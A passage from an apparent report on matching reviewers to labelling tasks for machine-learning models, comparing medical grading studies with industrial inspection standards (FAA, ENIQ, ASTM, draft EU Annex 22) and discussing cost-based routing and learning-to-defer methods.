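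Medical training also made less difference in judging eye photographs. In *The assessment of fundus image quality labeling reliability among graders*, Laurik-Feuerstein, Sapahia and colleagues (2022) asked eight people to judge the quality of 200 photographs of the retina, the light-sensitive layer at the back of the eye. The medical group consisted of three ophthalmologists and an optometrist, and the other group of two computer scientists, a lawyer and a teacher. Everyone received the same tutorial, with sample images.

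The graders sorted the photographs into four categories, from excellent to insufficient, based on focus, brightness, framing and marks such as dust or eyelashes. The researchers measured agreement with weighted kappa, which penalises disagreements between neighbouring categories less than those between distant ones.

| Categories | Medical background | No medical background |
|---|---|---|
| All four | 0.590 | 0.554 |
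| Three (excellent and good merged) | 0.657 | 0.627 |
| Two (the better two against the poorer two) | 0.715 | 0.625 |

The gap is tiny with four categories and wider when the only question is whether a photograph belongs in the better or the poorer half. With only four people in each group, the widening could be chance, but it could also mean that clinicians are better at recognizing which flaws would interfere with a diagnosis. The table also doesn't cover the most practical question, whether a photograph is usable at all, because the poorer half includes many that are adequate.

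The gap is small partly because the clinicians agreed only moderately with each other. Two graders, one from each group, wanted clearer definitions of focus and lighting, which hiring more ophthalmologists wouldn't provide. Software has since become an alternative to both groups for this job. In a 2025 screening project in Taiwan, a program checked photographs on the spot and prompted a retake if one was too blurred or dark.

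### What each task demands

The people without specialist training did best when they could see the evidence and learn from the instructions what counted. A drain is visible, and a few pictures can show what it looks like. People can recognise blur and poor lighting in a photograph without knowing about eye disease. Most of the heart's outline is visible too.

The harder tasks required knowledge that was in neither the data nor the instructions. A reader outlining the vena cava needs to know where the vein lies when its edges have faded. Labeling a brain MRI report requires knowing the specialty's vocabulary and having a sense of what such reports leave out. The neurologist's six months of preparation did not provide enough of this knowledge.

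On a single chest X-ray, a question about a drain can be easy, one about the edge of the vena cava moderately hard, and one about pneumonia impossible even for a specialist to settle without more information. If a project assigns reviewers by image, it will either waste specialists' time on the drain or leave the pneumonia question to operators.

### The usual tiers

Medicine had levels of reviewer long before machine learning. *Expert Discussions Improve Comprehension of Difficult Cases in Medical Image Assessment* (Schaekermann, Cai and colleagues, 2020) describes three levels in eye care. Optometrists are the largest group trained to assess the retina, and they usually refer difficult cases. General ophthalmologists are doctors who have completed several years of training in eye care. Retina specialists have two more years of training on the retina alone. The paper cites a ratio of nearly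 five optometrists to every ophthalmologist.

Labelling projects tend to follow a similar pattern:

| Work | Usual reviewer | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Visible objects and image quality | Trained operator | Is there a chest drain? |
| Routine findings and clear anatomy | General clinician or junior specialist | Where is the edge of the lung? |
| Diagnosis, especially between similar diseases | Specialist | Which disease damaged this retina? |
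| Test labels for a diagnostic model | Several specialists, with adjudication | Does this scan show a bleed? |

Adjudication is a set procedure for settling disagreements between reviewers. It is most common for test labels, but the brain MRI team also used it for training labels. This was possible with 5,000 short reports but would be far more expensive with a million scans.

The tiers are a reasonable starting point, but a qualification is only a rough sign of skill at any one task. Laurik-Feuerstein and colleagues cite a study in China by McKenna and colleagues, in which four graders with no medical background spent a month learning to grade diabetic eye disease. Their accuracy was good, while rural ophthalmologists did relatively poorly. Grading this disease is a diagnostic task, so under the table it would go to a specialist. In this study, intensive practice on the exact task seems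 to have helped more than a broader qualification.

The tiers also leave out severity, which can justify a second operator even for a label as easy as a chest drain.

### Teaching generalists from specialists' disagreements

Another way to deal with a shortage of specialists is to pass some of their knowledge on to generalists. Adjudication produces a useful record for this because specialists who disagree have to explain their reasons. In 2020, Schaekermann and colleagues tested whether generalists could learn from these explanations.

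Three retina specialists independently labelled 499 cases for signs of four diseases that can look alike. They agreed on 329. For each of the other 170, they took turns reviewing the photograph, writing down their reasoning and changing their answers if another specialist had persuaded them. This continued until all three agreed or each had reviewed the case five times. The purpose was to create reliable test labels for models, and the written discussions were a by-product.

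The researchers sorted the disputed cases by the reason for the dispute, then paired cases that had the same reason and final answer. One case from each pair went into a training set of 36 and the other into a test set of 36. Ten generalist eye care professionals labelled the training set. Afterwards, all ten could see which of their answers were wrong, but only some could also read what the specialists had written about those cases.

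Labellers who read the discussions reported that they better understood why the right answer was right and were more likely to intend to change how they labelled. On the test set, their average accuracy was significantly better for one of the four diseases.

One significant difference across four diseases is weak evidence, and ten people are too few to detect anything but a large effect on the others. The test also favoured the method, because every test case was paired with a training case that had divided the specialists for the same reason. In ordinary work, a generalist would meet new kinds of difficulty. Understanding improved more clearly, but that doesn't always lead to better labels.

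Similar methods have since raised agreement between two graduate students labelling medical abstracts and improved the accuracy of the language models in He and colleagues' tutoring study. Keeping a record of each adjudication takes almost no extra work, so a project that already adjudicates its labels might as well try using the records as training material.

### Specialists behind a community screening tool

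Specialists can also set the standard for a tool that other people use. In *Mobile AI-Assisted Oral Lesion Triage for Community Oral Cancer Screening*, Liu, Huang and colleagues (2026) tested a model at screening events in eastern Taiwan, where oral cancer is common but there are few specialists. Between June and December 2025, trained non-specialist staff used handheld devices to photograph the mouths of 602 people. The model gave each finding a colour: green for no action, yellow for follow-up, and red for referral to a specialist.

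Three board-certified oral and maxillofacial specialists then reviewed all 4,283 usable photographs, including those in which the model had found nothing. They worked independently, then met to settle their disagreements, and their consensus was the reference standard. Taking biopsies from all the participants would have been neither practical nor ethical, so "high-risk" here means that the specialists thought a lesion needed referral.

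| | High-risk according to specialists | Not high-risk |
|---|---|---|
| Model gave red | 12 | 56 |
| Model did not give red | 4 | 3,928 |

The model found 12 of the 16 high-risk lesions, a sensitivity of 75%. With so few lesions, the true sensitivity could be from about 50% to 90%. Only 12 of its 68 red flags were right. Its overall accuracy of 98.5% is not very informative, because nearly all the photographs showed no lesion.

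The specialists found the four misses only because they looked beyond the model's red flags. Two were lesions that the model hadn't detected, and two were lesions that it had marked yellow or green.

Even specialists found some of the lesions hard to judge. Their overall agreement before the meeting was very high (multi-rater kappa of 0.92), but they disagreed about 112 lesions, seven times the number of high-risk lesions in the whole study. When Liu and colleagues counted only the cases on which all three specialists had agreed from the start, 10 of 22 red flags were correct. When they included the disputed cases, 12 of 68 were correct, so leaving out those cases would have made the model look much more reliable than it was.

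The specialists could see the model's colours while they judged, so its answers may have influenced theirs. The FDA's draft asks companies to report this detail. Blinded specialists might have disagreed with the model more often. The results also exclude the 11% of photographs that the staff failed to take properly or that were too poor to use, and a clinic would still have to deal with those patients.

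The nonspecialists in this project took the photographs and retook the bad ones. Liu and colleagues didn't test whether the nonspecialists could judge the lesions, so the results support letting trained operators collect the images but not letting them overrule the model.

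## How industry sets the reviewer's level, and how this differs from medicine

A wrong industrial label may put a used phone in the wrong price band, which matters less than almost any medical labeling error, or it may leave a cracked weld in a nuclear reactor, which can matter as much as the most serious one. In most of the medical projects above, specialists read the cases themselves, but in industry experts more often write the instructions, settle disputes and test the reviewers, while people with less training judge the individual items.

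### Used phones

The used-phone project relied on warehouse-trained annotators, with a senior inspector for disputes, which suits a label whose worst result is usually a wrong price for one phone. Agreement was high on every field that Deng and colleagues measured:

| Field | Cohen's kappa |
|---|---|
| Storage capacity | 0.94 |
| Phone model | 0.89 |
| Which sides of the phone the photographs show | 0.88 |
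| Whether the phone is locked | 0.86 |
| Severity of cosmetic damage | 0.81 |

A lock can block a phone's sale, while a misjudged scratch only changes the price. Yet the annotators agreed less about locks than about the phone's model. The senior inspector would probably use a spare hour better by rechecking locks than by rechecking a random selection of fields.

The reference standard for each phone has two parts. One records the damage visible in the photographs, and the other comes from the diagnostic screenshots and the forms that staff filled in. When the two conflict, a fixed rule settles the matter without a senior person. The staff's entries take priority for the grade they gave, for risks such as water damage and for anything that blocks a sale, while the photographs take priority for where the damage is and how bad it looks.

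The warehouse provides a later check, because it quotes a price once the phone has arrived. The project's model-based system proposed prices for 298 orders on which a quote was possible, and 71% of them were within 10% of the warehouse's quote and 84% were within 20%. A hospital seldom finds out whether a label was right so soon and for so many cases.

The same system also matched the reference perfectly on the location of defects. Deng and colleagues treat this as a reason for more checks, including one on where the annotations came from. A perfect score can result from an excellent model or from a source shared by the model and the reference.

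### Bridges

In *Cracks in the Foundation*, Farronato, Avogaro and colleagues (2026) released 12,896 photographs of civil infrastructure, mainly European bridges, with more than 100,000 outlines of six kinds of damage, such as cracks, rust and spalling (concrete breaking away from the surface). The researchers considered crowdsourcing impractical because a missed defect can contribute to a collapse and fine deterioration can look like a shadow. They didn't have civil engineers draw the outlines either.

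An outside labelling company drew them, following guidelines that the researchers wrote with domain experts. The guidelines described each kind of damage, with examples and typical false alarms, and there were separate versions for drone and phone pictures and for different structures. Each new combination of camera and structure went through three stages:

1. The annotators labelled a pilot of 10 to 50 images. The project reviewed the whole pilot and worked on it with the annotators until the quality was acceptable.
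2. The annotators labelled a full batch of about 500 to 1,000 images, and their own company checked it.
3. The project's machine-learning researchers, whom domain experts had trained, audited a tenth of the images. If the rate of misses or of false alarms was above 10%, they sent the whole batch back.

The researchers reviewed every image in the first five batches, partly to confirm that checking a tenth was enough to judge a batch. When the annotators reported an unclear case, the domain experts decided it, and their answer became a new example in the guidelines. The annotators could therefore apply the engineers' knowledge to thousands of images that no engineer needed to look at. The people who drew the outlines and the people who audited them were closer to trained operators than to domain experts.

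The audit is weakest for rare damage. The images have about eight defects each, so a tenth of a batch contains roughly 400 to 800 defects. Cracks with mineral deposits, which show that water is seeping through, make up 1.6% of all defects, or about 6 to 13 in the sample. The batch could pass even if the annotators missed all of them, provided they did well on the rest. A separate limit for each kind of damage would prevent this, but the auditors would have to check many more images of the rare kinds.

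Two other gaps are harder to close. Before labelling started, the project removed images judged to have no defect of interest, so if somebody overlooked an image's only crack at that stage, the image never reached an auditor. The experts also saw unclear cases only when an annotator recognised them as unclear, so an annotator who confidently mistook a crack for a shadow would not have asked them about it.

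A limit of 10% missing defects is tolerable here because nobody should rely on these labels to keep a bridge safe yet. The best model's outlines scored about 24 out of 100, which Farronato and colleagues consider insufficient for real use. If a bridge owner wanted to use a later model to choose which structures an engineer visits, its test labels would need a much higher harm class, and missing a tenth of the defects would no longer be acceptable.

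### What certified inspectors may decide

Inspectors of aircraft, pipelines and reactors use non-destructive testing to look for flaws without damaging the part. They may use X-rays, ultrasound, magnetic particles or a dye that seeps into surface cracks. A signal that needs explaining is called an indication, and it could come from a crack or from something harmless, such as the edge of the part.

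The people who explain these signals usually hold a certificate at one of three levels. The FAA's *Training, Qualification, and Certification of Nondestructive Inspection Personnel* (2014), an advisory document from the US aviation regulator, sets out what each level involves. The last column gives the recommended minimum for ultrasonic testing.

| Level | What the person may decide | Training and experience |
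|---|---|---|
| Trainee | Nothing alone | – |
| Level 1 Special (optional) | The result of one task on one kind of component, such as an electrical test of aircraft wheels | Enough for that task |
| Level 1 | Whether to accept or reject a part in specific tests, following a specific procedure and with guidance from a higher level | 40 hours in class, 480 hours of experience |
| Level 2 | How to set up the equipment, and what the results mean, in every technique of the method that the employer uses | 40 more hours in class, 1,440 hours of experience |
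| Level 3 | Which method to use, whether a procedure is adequate, and how to interpret the codes and standards | For example, an engineering degree and a year of work comparable to Level 2 |

A Level 1 inspector may accept or reject an aircraft part after a few months' training. That can be safe because a Level 3 inspector has approved the procedure and somebody more senior is available for guidance. The bridge project also used expert judgement written down in advance, and both arrangements have the same weakness, which is that a procedure covers only the flaws its author foresaw.

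A Level 1 Special inspector is almost exactly a trained operator, since the employer trains and certifies that person for one task. Only Level 3 inspectors should have the authority to approve procedures, and they can also run the training and examinations. Many machine-learning projects have no role equivalent to Level 3, so nobody with a recognised qualification has to approve the labelling instructions.

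The recommended hours depend on the method. Level 1 dye testing calls for 160 hours of experience, a third of the figure for ultrasound, probably because the dye makes a crack visible while an ultrasonic signal takes more interpretation. But the hours are the same whether a part's failure would be a nuisance or would bring down the aircraft. The certificate is therefore good evidence of whether an inspector can handle difficult data, but an organisation has to account for severity separately.

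A certificate also applies to only one method, so a Level 2 inspector in dye testing isn't an expert on X-ray images. The FAA notes that the United States has no national certifying agency, that employers issue most certificates, and that these generally don't transfer to another employer. A new employer can accept an inspector's earlier level based on documents, but must first verify that the old programme met the new employer's requirements. A project that hires a Level 2 inspector to check labels should ask which method the certificate covers and then test the inspector on the project's images.

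### How much proof a nuclear inspection needs

Nuclear operators in Europe have a procedure that treats severity and difficulty separately. It comes from the European Network for Inspection and Qualification (ENIQ), a network led by power companies. Qualification here means gathering evidence that an inspection will find the flaws it is supposed to find. ENIQ's *Qualification Levels and Approaches* (August 2025) explains how to qualify inspections. It contains no rule on who should label data for a model, so a labelling project can apply it only by analogy.

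The plant's operator first sets a qualification level, sometimes in agreement with the regulator. The level is a number that reflects how much assurance the plant needs from the inspection, and ENIQ considers three levels practical. It depends mainly on how significant the component is for safety or risk, and on whether the inspection is the main or only assurance that the component is sound or one precaution alongside maintenance, water chemistry and continuous monitoring. Past failures and gaps in the engineers' knowledge, for instance about how fast cracks grow, can also affect the level.

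A qualification body then decides what kind of evidence that level requires. Novelty, complexity and technical difficulty matter only at this stage, and they mainly shape the detailed plan. An ultrasonic inspection of a complicated weld in austenitic steel, whose coarse grain scatters sound, needs more work than one of a simple weld in a ferritic steel pipe at the same level. For the simple weld, a written technical case may be enough, without practical trials.

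A reactor pressure vessel would require the highest level of evidence. The test pieces might copy the vessel's shape and metal structure and contain flaws made as realistic as possible. At a lower level, flat plates with simple notches may be enough. At the lowest level, the qualification could consist of a short statement based on existing evidence.

ENIQ also allows a high qualification level based on consequence alone when a component's failure would be catastrophic, even if the component almost never fails. This is close to the rule for choosing a harm class when the probability is too small to measure.

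The people who know what a failure would do set the level before anyone estimates how much work the inspection will take, so they aren't tempted to understate the harm to avoid a difficult and expensive inspection. The roles are also separate, and higher levels generally require a more independent qualification body. In a typical labelling project, by contrast, one team may rate the harm, choose the reviewers and decide whether the reviewers did well enough.

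A high level of assurance doesn't always require a highly qualified reviewer. If a dangerous flaw is easy to see, the necessary proof might be evidence that trained operators find it reliably.

ENIQ gives no formula for setting the level and recommends "informed judgment", because every inspection is different. Two plants could therefore rate the same weld differently, and ENIQ recognises that consistency is the main practical difficulty with using different levels. It insists that inspectors take the same care at every level, so a low level reduces the evidence the plant collects beforehand but not the inspector's care.

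### Four ways to use a model in an inspection

Four years earlier, ENIQ's *Qualification of Non-Destructive Testing Systems that Make Use of Machine Learning* (2021) had distinguished four uses of a model by what they leave to the human analyst:

| Use of the model | What the analyst still does | What the qualification must cover |
|---|---|---|
| Independent second check | Analyses all the data without help | In principle nothing new, but in practice the model, because its results may influence the analyst |
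| Support | Analyses all the data, with alerts from the model, and remains responsible | The model |
| Partial replacement | Analyses only the areas that the model marks as suspicious | Above all, the model's ability to detect and locate flaws |
| Full replacement | Nothing | Detecting, locating, describing and measuring flaws |

Suppose, as an invented example, that the analyst alone misses 15% of flaws, the model alone misses 10%, and their errors are independent. If the model is used as a second check, and a flaw counts as found when either finds it, together they miss 1.5%. With partial replacement, the analyst reviews only the areas the model marks, so never sees the 10% of flaws that the model missed. If the analyst also misses 15% of the flaws in the marked areas, the total miss rate is 23.5%, which is worse than the analyst's 15% without the model.

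An analyst who has only a few marked areas to look at may well do better than that. But even a perfect analyst couldn't bring the miss rate below 10%, so a plant that hired a better one to reduce missed flaws would be misspending its money. Partial replacement does reduce false alarms. If the analyst and the model each independently raise false alarms on 5% of sound areas, requiring both to agree reduces the false alarm rate to 0.25%, compared with 9.75% when an alarm from either one counts.

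ENIQ concludes that a model needs qualification in all four uses. It recommends a blind trial, in which the qualification body controls the test data and the developers have no prior information about them. The model must also be frozen, meaning it no longer learns, because otherwise the plant would use a different model from the one that passed.

Inspection has the advantage that its training labels can come from test pieces in which the position, type and orientation of each flaw are on record. No reviewer has to judge whether these images show a crack. An expert is still needed to judge whether the artificial flaws look enough like natural ones.

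ENIQ also suggests watching the rate of false calls, its term for false alarms. Sound areas vastly outnumber flaws, so when a model is given data unlike its training data, the first sign of trouble will probably be a rise in false calls. Monitoring this takes little extra effort, because operators will notice the alarms they have to dismiss. It doesn't work for every kind of model, as a case from the pharmaceutical industry shows.

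### The draft EU rule for medicine factories

Making medicines is industrial work, but mistakes in the factory can harm patients. The European Commission and the Pharmaceutical Inspection Co-operation Scheme (PIC/S), a group of medicines inspectorates, have drafted rules for AI in these factories. PIC/S's *Annex 22* would apply to models that directly affect patient safety, product quality or data integrity, such as one that accepts or rejects a finished product.

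The PIC/S draft is unusually specific about test labels. Manufacturers should verify them by a process that ensures "a very high degree of correctness", which may include independent verification by several experts, validated equipment or laboratory tests. The FDA's draft advice for medical devices also leaves the choice of labeller to the company, but the PIC/S draft treats instruments and experts as equally acceptable. If a laboratory test can identify a speck in a vial, the manufacturer doesn't need a panel of inspectors to decide what it is.

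Other clauses keep the test separate from the model's development. Staff who have had access to the test data should not help train the model. If a company is too small for that, they may work on training only alongside a colleague who hasn't seen the test data. A physical object used in the final test should not normally have been used in training, so a second photograph of the same vial doesn't count as a new case. PIC/S also advises against using test labels produced by a generative model.

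Under a clause headed "No decrease", a model must perform at least as well as the process it replaces. To show this, a company must first measure how well its current inspectors perform. This standard could be low, since some evidence suggests that factory inspectors miss up to a quarter of certain defects. A model that missed as many would satisfy the clause, so the subject expert who sets the acceptance criteria should treat it as a minimum. The draft lets the criteria differ between subgroups, such as types and severities of defect, so the limit could be stricter for dangerous defects.

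The draft also allows a company to test a model less thoroughly if a human operator makes the final decision. The company must then describe the operator's responsibility, monitor the operator's training and consistency as it would for any manual process, and keep records. Depending on how critical the process is, someone may have to review every output. PIC/S doesn't specify a qualification for this operator.

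In Pharmaceutical Online's *What Europe's Draft Annex 22 Actually Asks Of Human Oversight Of AI*, the consultant Sachin Bhandari describes how such a review can fail. A drug company used a model to read reports of deviations (departures from the proper manufacturing process) and propose a risk class for each. The quality team approved every classification, and each one looked reasonable. During a periodic review, Bhandari's team sorted the results by site and found that no deviation at one site had been classed as high-risk.

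The model was trained on data from a factory that made sterile products, but this site did packaging. It relied on words such as "sterile" and rated events without them as medium or low, including some that should have been high. Because the unfamiliar data made the model underrate events, a company that watched only for a rise in false alarms, as ENIQ suggests for inspection, would have missed these errors. A sudden fall in the share of serious labels deserves as much attention as a rise.

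Quality assurance staff approved these labels and were presumably competent to judge a deviation. More expertise might have helped with individual reports, but the pattern was visible only across several months of reports. Whoever compares results by site needs to see results from all the sites, but doesn't need to know much about sterile manufacturing.

The text may still change a good deal. The public consultation in 2025 drew about 1,300 comments. In February, the European Medicines Agency (EMA, 2026) said it expected to publish the final version by the end of the year, but by mid-June it expected to publish in early 2027 (EMA, 2026). The article in Pharmaceutical Online still described the text as a consultation draft on 4 November.

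One open question is whether the final version will keep the draft's advice against using generative AI and other models with variable output in critical work. According to EMA's *Good manufacturing practice* page, the agency held a workshop on this on 30 June and 1 July 2026. Experts spoke, and the drafting group then reviewed their contributions in private. EMA asked the experts what form of human oversight a factory would still need if technical safeguards were in place, and whether there are critical decisions for which no combination of safeguards and oversight would be enough. It expected a report from the workshop. If the final version allows generative models, the operator's role will become more important, because testing can't cover every answer such a model might give.

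### Line operators and quality experts

ASTM, a standards organisation, has a more detailed guide to who does what in factories that X-ray their products. Its *Standard Guide for the Qualification and Control of the Assisted Defect Recognition* (2021) covers software that marks possible flaws for a human operator, but not software that accepts or rejects parts without one.

A "process expert" establishes the reference standard by locating, measuring and numbering every indication above a minimum size. ASTM's examples of process experts include certified Level 3 inspectors and subject specialists, but also software experts and statisticians. This range makes sense for a group, which needs several skills, but if a company appoints only one person, that person may not be able to read an X-ray.

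Before the software goes into use, specialists in manufacturing, inspection and the software itself list the ways it could fail, such as missing a pore that is too small to detect or a flaw near the edge of the part. The test set should include examples of each. When natural examples are too rare, as they often are, ASTM accepts carefully made simulated images. PIC/S is more reluctant to accept generated test data and wants manufacturers to justify it fully. Both positions are understandable, since a simulated flaw is better than none but may be easier to find than a real one.

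A test must include many flaws to prove a high detection rate. By ASTM's figures, if a system finds 97% of the flaws in a test, the test must contain 461 flaws to show with 95% confidence that the system's true rate is no more than two percentage points lower. A five-point margin requires 115 flaws. When an operator will make the final decision in production, ASTM recommends testing the operator and the software together, because the company needs to know how many flaws the two together miss.

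On the line, the operator evaluates each mark the software makes. In one of ASTM's examples, the software shows a tick box beside every mark and doesn't register the inspection as complete until the operator has ticked them all. Someone also runs a reference part through the system at the start and end of each shift to check whether the X-ray detector is deteriorating. These are tasks for a trained operator, and the experts do most of their work before the shift begins.

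The tick boxes show that the operator responded to each mark, but not how carefully the operator looked. They also cover only what the software marked. An operator in a hurry may stop searching the rest of the image, and the factory will then have moved from what ENIQ calls support to partial replacement without deciding to. The factory could check whether operators still search for themselves by occasionally including test images with a known flaw that the software misses.

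Lloyd's Register, which certifies ships, advises that qualified personnel and their organisations remain responsible for the outcome of an AI-assisted inspection. The operator who checks the labels will often not be the most qualified person involved, so a company should decide in advance who is responsible for a missed flaw and give that person the power to stop the production line or change the procedure.

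### Medicine and industry compared

The two sectors differ in several ways that affect the choice of reviewer, but there are exceptions to every one of them:

| | Medicine | Industry |
|---|---|---|
| Source of truth | Mostly the consensus of specialists, sometimes a biopsy or a later examination | Often the object itself, which staff can measure, test or build with known flaws, but human judgement for bridges and cosmetic damage |
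| How reviewers prove their competence | Professional qualification and years of practice | Certificate for one method, or training and tests by the employer |
| Case volume | From a few patients with a rare disease to a whole screening programme | From a single reactor weld to every item on a production line |
| Cost of a false alarm | A specialist's time, an unnecessary biopsy, or a drug withheld from someone who needs it | A retest, a discarded part, or a lower offer for a phone |
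| Who bears the harm of a miss | The patient | The company, its customers or the public |

The largest practical difference between industry and medicine is in how they can find out whether a label is correct. A company can cut open a suspicious casting, but nobody would biopsy everyone at a screening event to check a model. A factory that keeps parts with known flaws can test each reviewer on them and rely less on diplomas. Not every industry can do this. The owner of a bridge can't take it apart to check a label, and Farronato and colleagues note that even experts may disagree about faint damage.

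False alarms usually do less harm in industry. ASTM accepts that factories will discard some sound parts to keep bad ones out of service, and regards a miss as the more serious error. Medicine can't always accept more false alarms to avoid misses, because a false alarm about bleeding may deprive a stroke patient of treatment. But a screening programme can handle a false alarm much as a factory does, by checking again.

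The reviewer a label needs depends more on how hard the label is to judge and how serious a miss would be than on whether it comes from medicine or industry. Trained operators can tell whether a chest X-ray shows a drain or a phone has a scratch. A faint bleed and an ambiguous signal from a reactor weld both need someone with years of practice, because they are hard to interpret and a miss could be fatal.

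The sector determines which laws apply and which qualifications people recognise, so a project can't ignore it. But it is a poor guide to how hard a label is to check or how much harm a mistake would do. Medicine could also adopt the best part of the industrial approach. A hospital could keep a set of scans whose diagnoses have been confirmed by surgery or later examinations, and test its reviewers on them, whatever their job titles.

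## Sending only some cases to the expert

In the invented factory, an expert charges $8 to check a metal part for cracks, and 98% of the parts have none. Most sound parts look sound to anybody, so a company that has the expert check all 10,000 parts in a batch spends most of its $80,000 on easy cases. Operators would check the same batch for $5,000, but they would also judge the few parts that need an expert, and they would miss 30 of the 200 cracks, compared with 10 for the expert.

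Routing uses a rule to decide whether the model alone, an operator or an expert handles each case, rather than using one reviewer for all of them. The rule relies on information available before anyone has looked at the case, usually a score from the model.

### From a score to a reviewer

Routing the metal parts takes three steps:

1. The model gives each part a score, which is its estimate of the probability that the part is cracked.
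2. A rule compares the score with two thresholds.
3. The company accepts parts below the lower threshold without review, sends parts above the upper one to the expert, and gives the rest to operators.

The thresholds come from the expected-cost comparison, applied to a single part instead of the average one. An operator's check costs $0.50 plus about $1 in false alarms (a 5% chance of a $20 retest), and it finds 85% of cracks. If *q* is the probability that this part is cracked and *H* is the harm of a missed crack, the check is worth its cost when

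$$q > \frac{1.50}{0.85\,H}$$

The expert costs $7.50 more than the operator, saves about $0.40 in false alarms and finds 10 more of every 100 cracks. The expert is therefore the better choice when *q* is above 7.10 / (0.10 × *H*).

| Harm of a missed crack | Accept without review below | Send to the expert above |
|---|---|---|
| $500 | 0.35% | 14% |
| $1,000 | 0.18% | 7.1% |
| $5,000 | 0.035% | 1.4% |
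| $50,000 | 0.0035% | 0.14% |

If the harm doubles, both thresholds halve. A part with a 1% chance of a crack goes to an operator if a missed crack costs $1,000, but to the expert if it costs $50,000. Some systems instead output confidence, the estimated probability that the model's label is right. A confidence threshold should rise as the harm becomes more severe.

### Three tiers for 10,000 parts

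Suppose a missed crack costs $1,000, so the thresholds are 0.18% and 7.1%. The model's scores might divide the batch like this (the fractions are averages over many batches):

| Tier | Parts | Cracked parts | Fees | Missed cracks | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accepted automatically | 7,000 | 10 | $0 | 10 | 0 |
| Operator | 2,500 | 40 | $1,250 | 6 | 123 |
| Expert | 500 | 150 | $4,000 | 7.5 | 10.5 |
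| Total | 10,000 | 200 | $5,250 | 23.5 | 133.5 |

The fees are close to the $5,000 operators would charge for checking everything, but the company misses 23.5 cracks instead of 30. With the harm and the retests included, routing costs about $31,400, compared with $44,800 for operators alone and $95,900 for the expert alone.

Ten of the remaining misses are confident errors, cracked parts that the model scored very low. As with partial replacement in a nuclear inspection, better reviewers can't prevent these misses, because no reviewer sees the parts. An expert checking the whole batch would also miss ten cracked parts.

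The example may also overestimate how well operators do. It assumes that they miss 15% of the cracks in their tier, the same as on ordinary parts, but cracks with fairly low scores may be faint ones that people overlook too. If operators missed 40% of the cracks in this tier, the total number of missed cracks would rise to 33.5, more than when operators check the whole batch. A pilot study should therefore measure reviewers' errors separately for low, medium and high scores.

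Adding a fourth route, retesting a part straight away, would improve the example. A retest costs only $20, so if it reliably finds cracks, this route is cheaper than asking the expert first once the risk is above about one in six.

### Checking scores against real errors

A score of 0.1% is only useful if about one in 1,000 parts with that score is cracked. A model is well calibrated if its scores match the real rates. A model can be good at ranking parts from safest to riskiest without being well calibrated.

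Suppose the model is overconfident, and the 7,000 parts it clears contain 40 cracks instead of 10. Their real risk is 0.57%, three times the threshold. The company loses $40,000 on parts it considered safe. An operator's check would have cut the cost of this tier to about $16,500, including fees, retests and the remaining misses.

To check the scores, the company can take parts that it didn't use in training, group them by score, and use the most reliable method available to find out which are cracked. If 3% of the parts in a group are cracked but their average score is 1%, the company should correct the scores or move the threshold. It should repeat the check when the camera, the supplier or the material changes, because any of these changes could affect how often the model is wrong at a given score.

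The lowest group is the most important to check and the hardest, because errors in it are so rare. By the rule of three, finding no cracks in 1,700 accepted parts would show that the risk is below 0.18%. But if the real risk is 10 in 7,000, which is low enough, a sample of that size will still contain at least one crack about nine times out of ten. The company would have to combine samples from many batches to get a clear answer.

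If a missed crack does $50,000 of harm, the threshold for automatic acceptance is 0.0035%, and a company would need about 85,000 parts without a crack to show that the risk is below that threshold. Without such evidence, it shouldn't accept any parts automatically, however high the model's confidence score is.

### Learning to defer

A threshold on the model's score doesn't account for what the reviewers are good at. Two parts might both have a 5% risk, one because of a scratch that any operator would recognise and the other because of a mark that only an expert can interpret. In learning to defer, engineers train a program, often called a router, to choose the reviewer for each case. They train it on cases for which they know the right label and the answers that the model and the reviewers gave. They can train the model and the router together or, in the two-stage version that Mao, Mohri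 and Zhong (2025) also analyse, keep an existing model and train only the router.

The objective is to make the combined cost of errors and fees as low as possible. DeSalvo, Mohri and colleagues (2025), in *Budgeted Multiple-Expert Deferral*, give one way to write the cost of sending case *x* to reviewer *k*:

$$c_k(x) = \alpha_k \times [\,k \text{ is wrong about } x\,] + \beta_k$$

The bracket equals 1 if the reviewer is wrong and 0 if right, α is the harm of the error, and β is the reviewer's fee. The model counts as one of the reviewers, usually with a very low fee. The router is trained to minimize the average cost of its choices.

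*Beyond Augmented-Action Surrogates for Multi-Expert Learning-to-Defer* (Montreuil, Carlier and colleagues, 2026) derives the best possible rule for when all errors do equal harm. The rule scores the model and each reviewer by their probability of being right about a case, minus their fee as a fraction of the harm, and the highest score gets the case. For example, the model might have an 80% chance of being right and no fee, while an operator has an 85% chance and charges $0.50, and an expert has a 95% chance and charges $8. If an error costs $50, the fees are 1% and 16% of the harm. The model then scores 80%, the operator 84% and the expert 79%, so the case goes to the operator. If an error costs $500, the scores are 80%, 84.9% and 93.4%, so the case goes to the expert.

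A program can't easily learn this rule directly. Training works by small adjustments, but each case goes to either the operator or the expert, so a small adjustment usually doesn't change who reviews it. Researchers therefore train the router on a smoother substitute for the real objective, and some substitutes produce a router that chooses reviewers badly.

Montreuil and colleagues showed this with artificial data for which they knew the best rule. In 15% of the cases, a specialist was right 75% of the time, while the model and a generalist were each right 60% of the time. In all other cases the model was right 90% of the time, and both experts did much worse. The router should therefore have sent the 15% to the specialist and left the rest to the model. The researchers trained routers with six methods:

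| Method | Cases sent to an expert | Rare cases sent to the specialist | Overall accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best possible rule | 15% | 100% | 87.8% |
| The researchers' own method | 15% | 99% | 87.5% |
| Two older methods (OvA and A-SM) | 15% | 99% | 87.5% |
| Mao25 | 0% | 0% | 85.2% |
| PiCCE | 18% | 0% | 84.3% |
| Additive cross-entropy | 87% | 100% | 55.4% |

PiCCE always chose the generalist when it deferred. In each training case it rewards only one correct expert, the one it already rates highest, and lowers its rating of any other. When the specialist was right about a rare case, the generalist was right too 73% of the time. Once the generalist had a small lead, PiCCE therefore rewarded the generalist instead of the specialist in most of these cases. Rare cases in which only the specialist was right made up 3% of the training data, too few to reverse the generalist's lead.

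Additive cross-entropy, by contrast, rewards every correct expert, so a case that both experts get right has three times the weight of one that neither gets right. This may be why the method deferred far too often. Mao25 never deferred, probably because its training signal was too weak to move it away from leaving every case to the model.

PiCCE's overall accuracy is only about three points below the best result, even though none of the rare cases reached the specialist. If those were the dangerous cases, a project that looked only at accuracy could deploy the router without noticing this failure. The project should also check where the router sends each kind of case.

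Montreuil and colleagues designed these data to expose a weakness in a rival method, so the failures may be less extreme elsewhere. On photographs that several people had labelled, their method was right 96.2% of the time and the other methods between 94.6% and 96.0%, compared with 89% for the model alone. But the person behind each answer could change from one photograph to the next, so there was no consistent specialist to overlook, and this test can't show whether the problem is common in practice.

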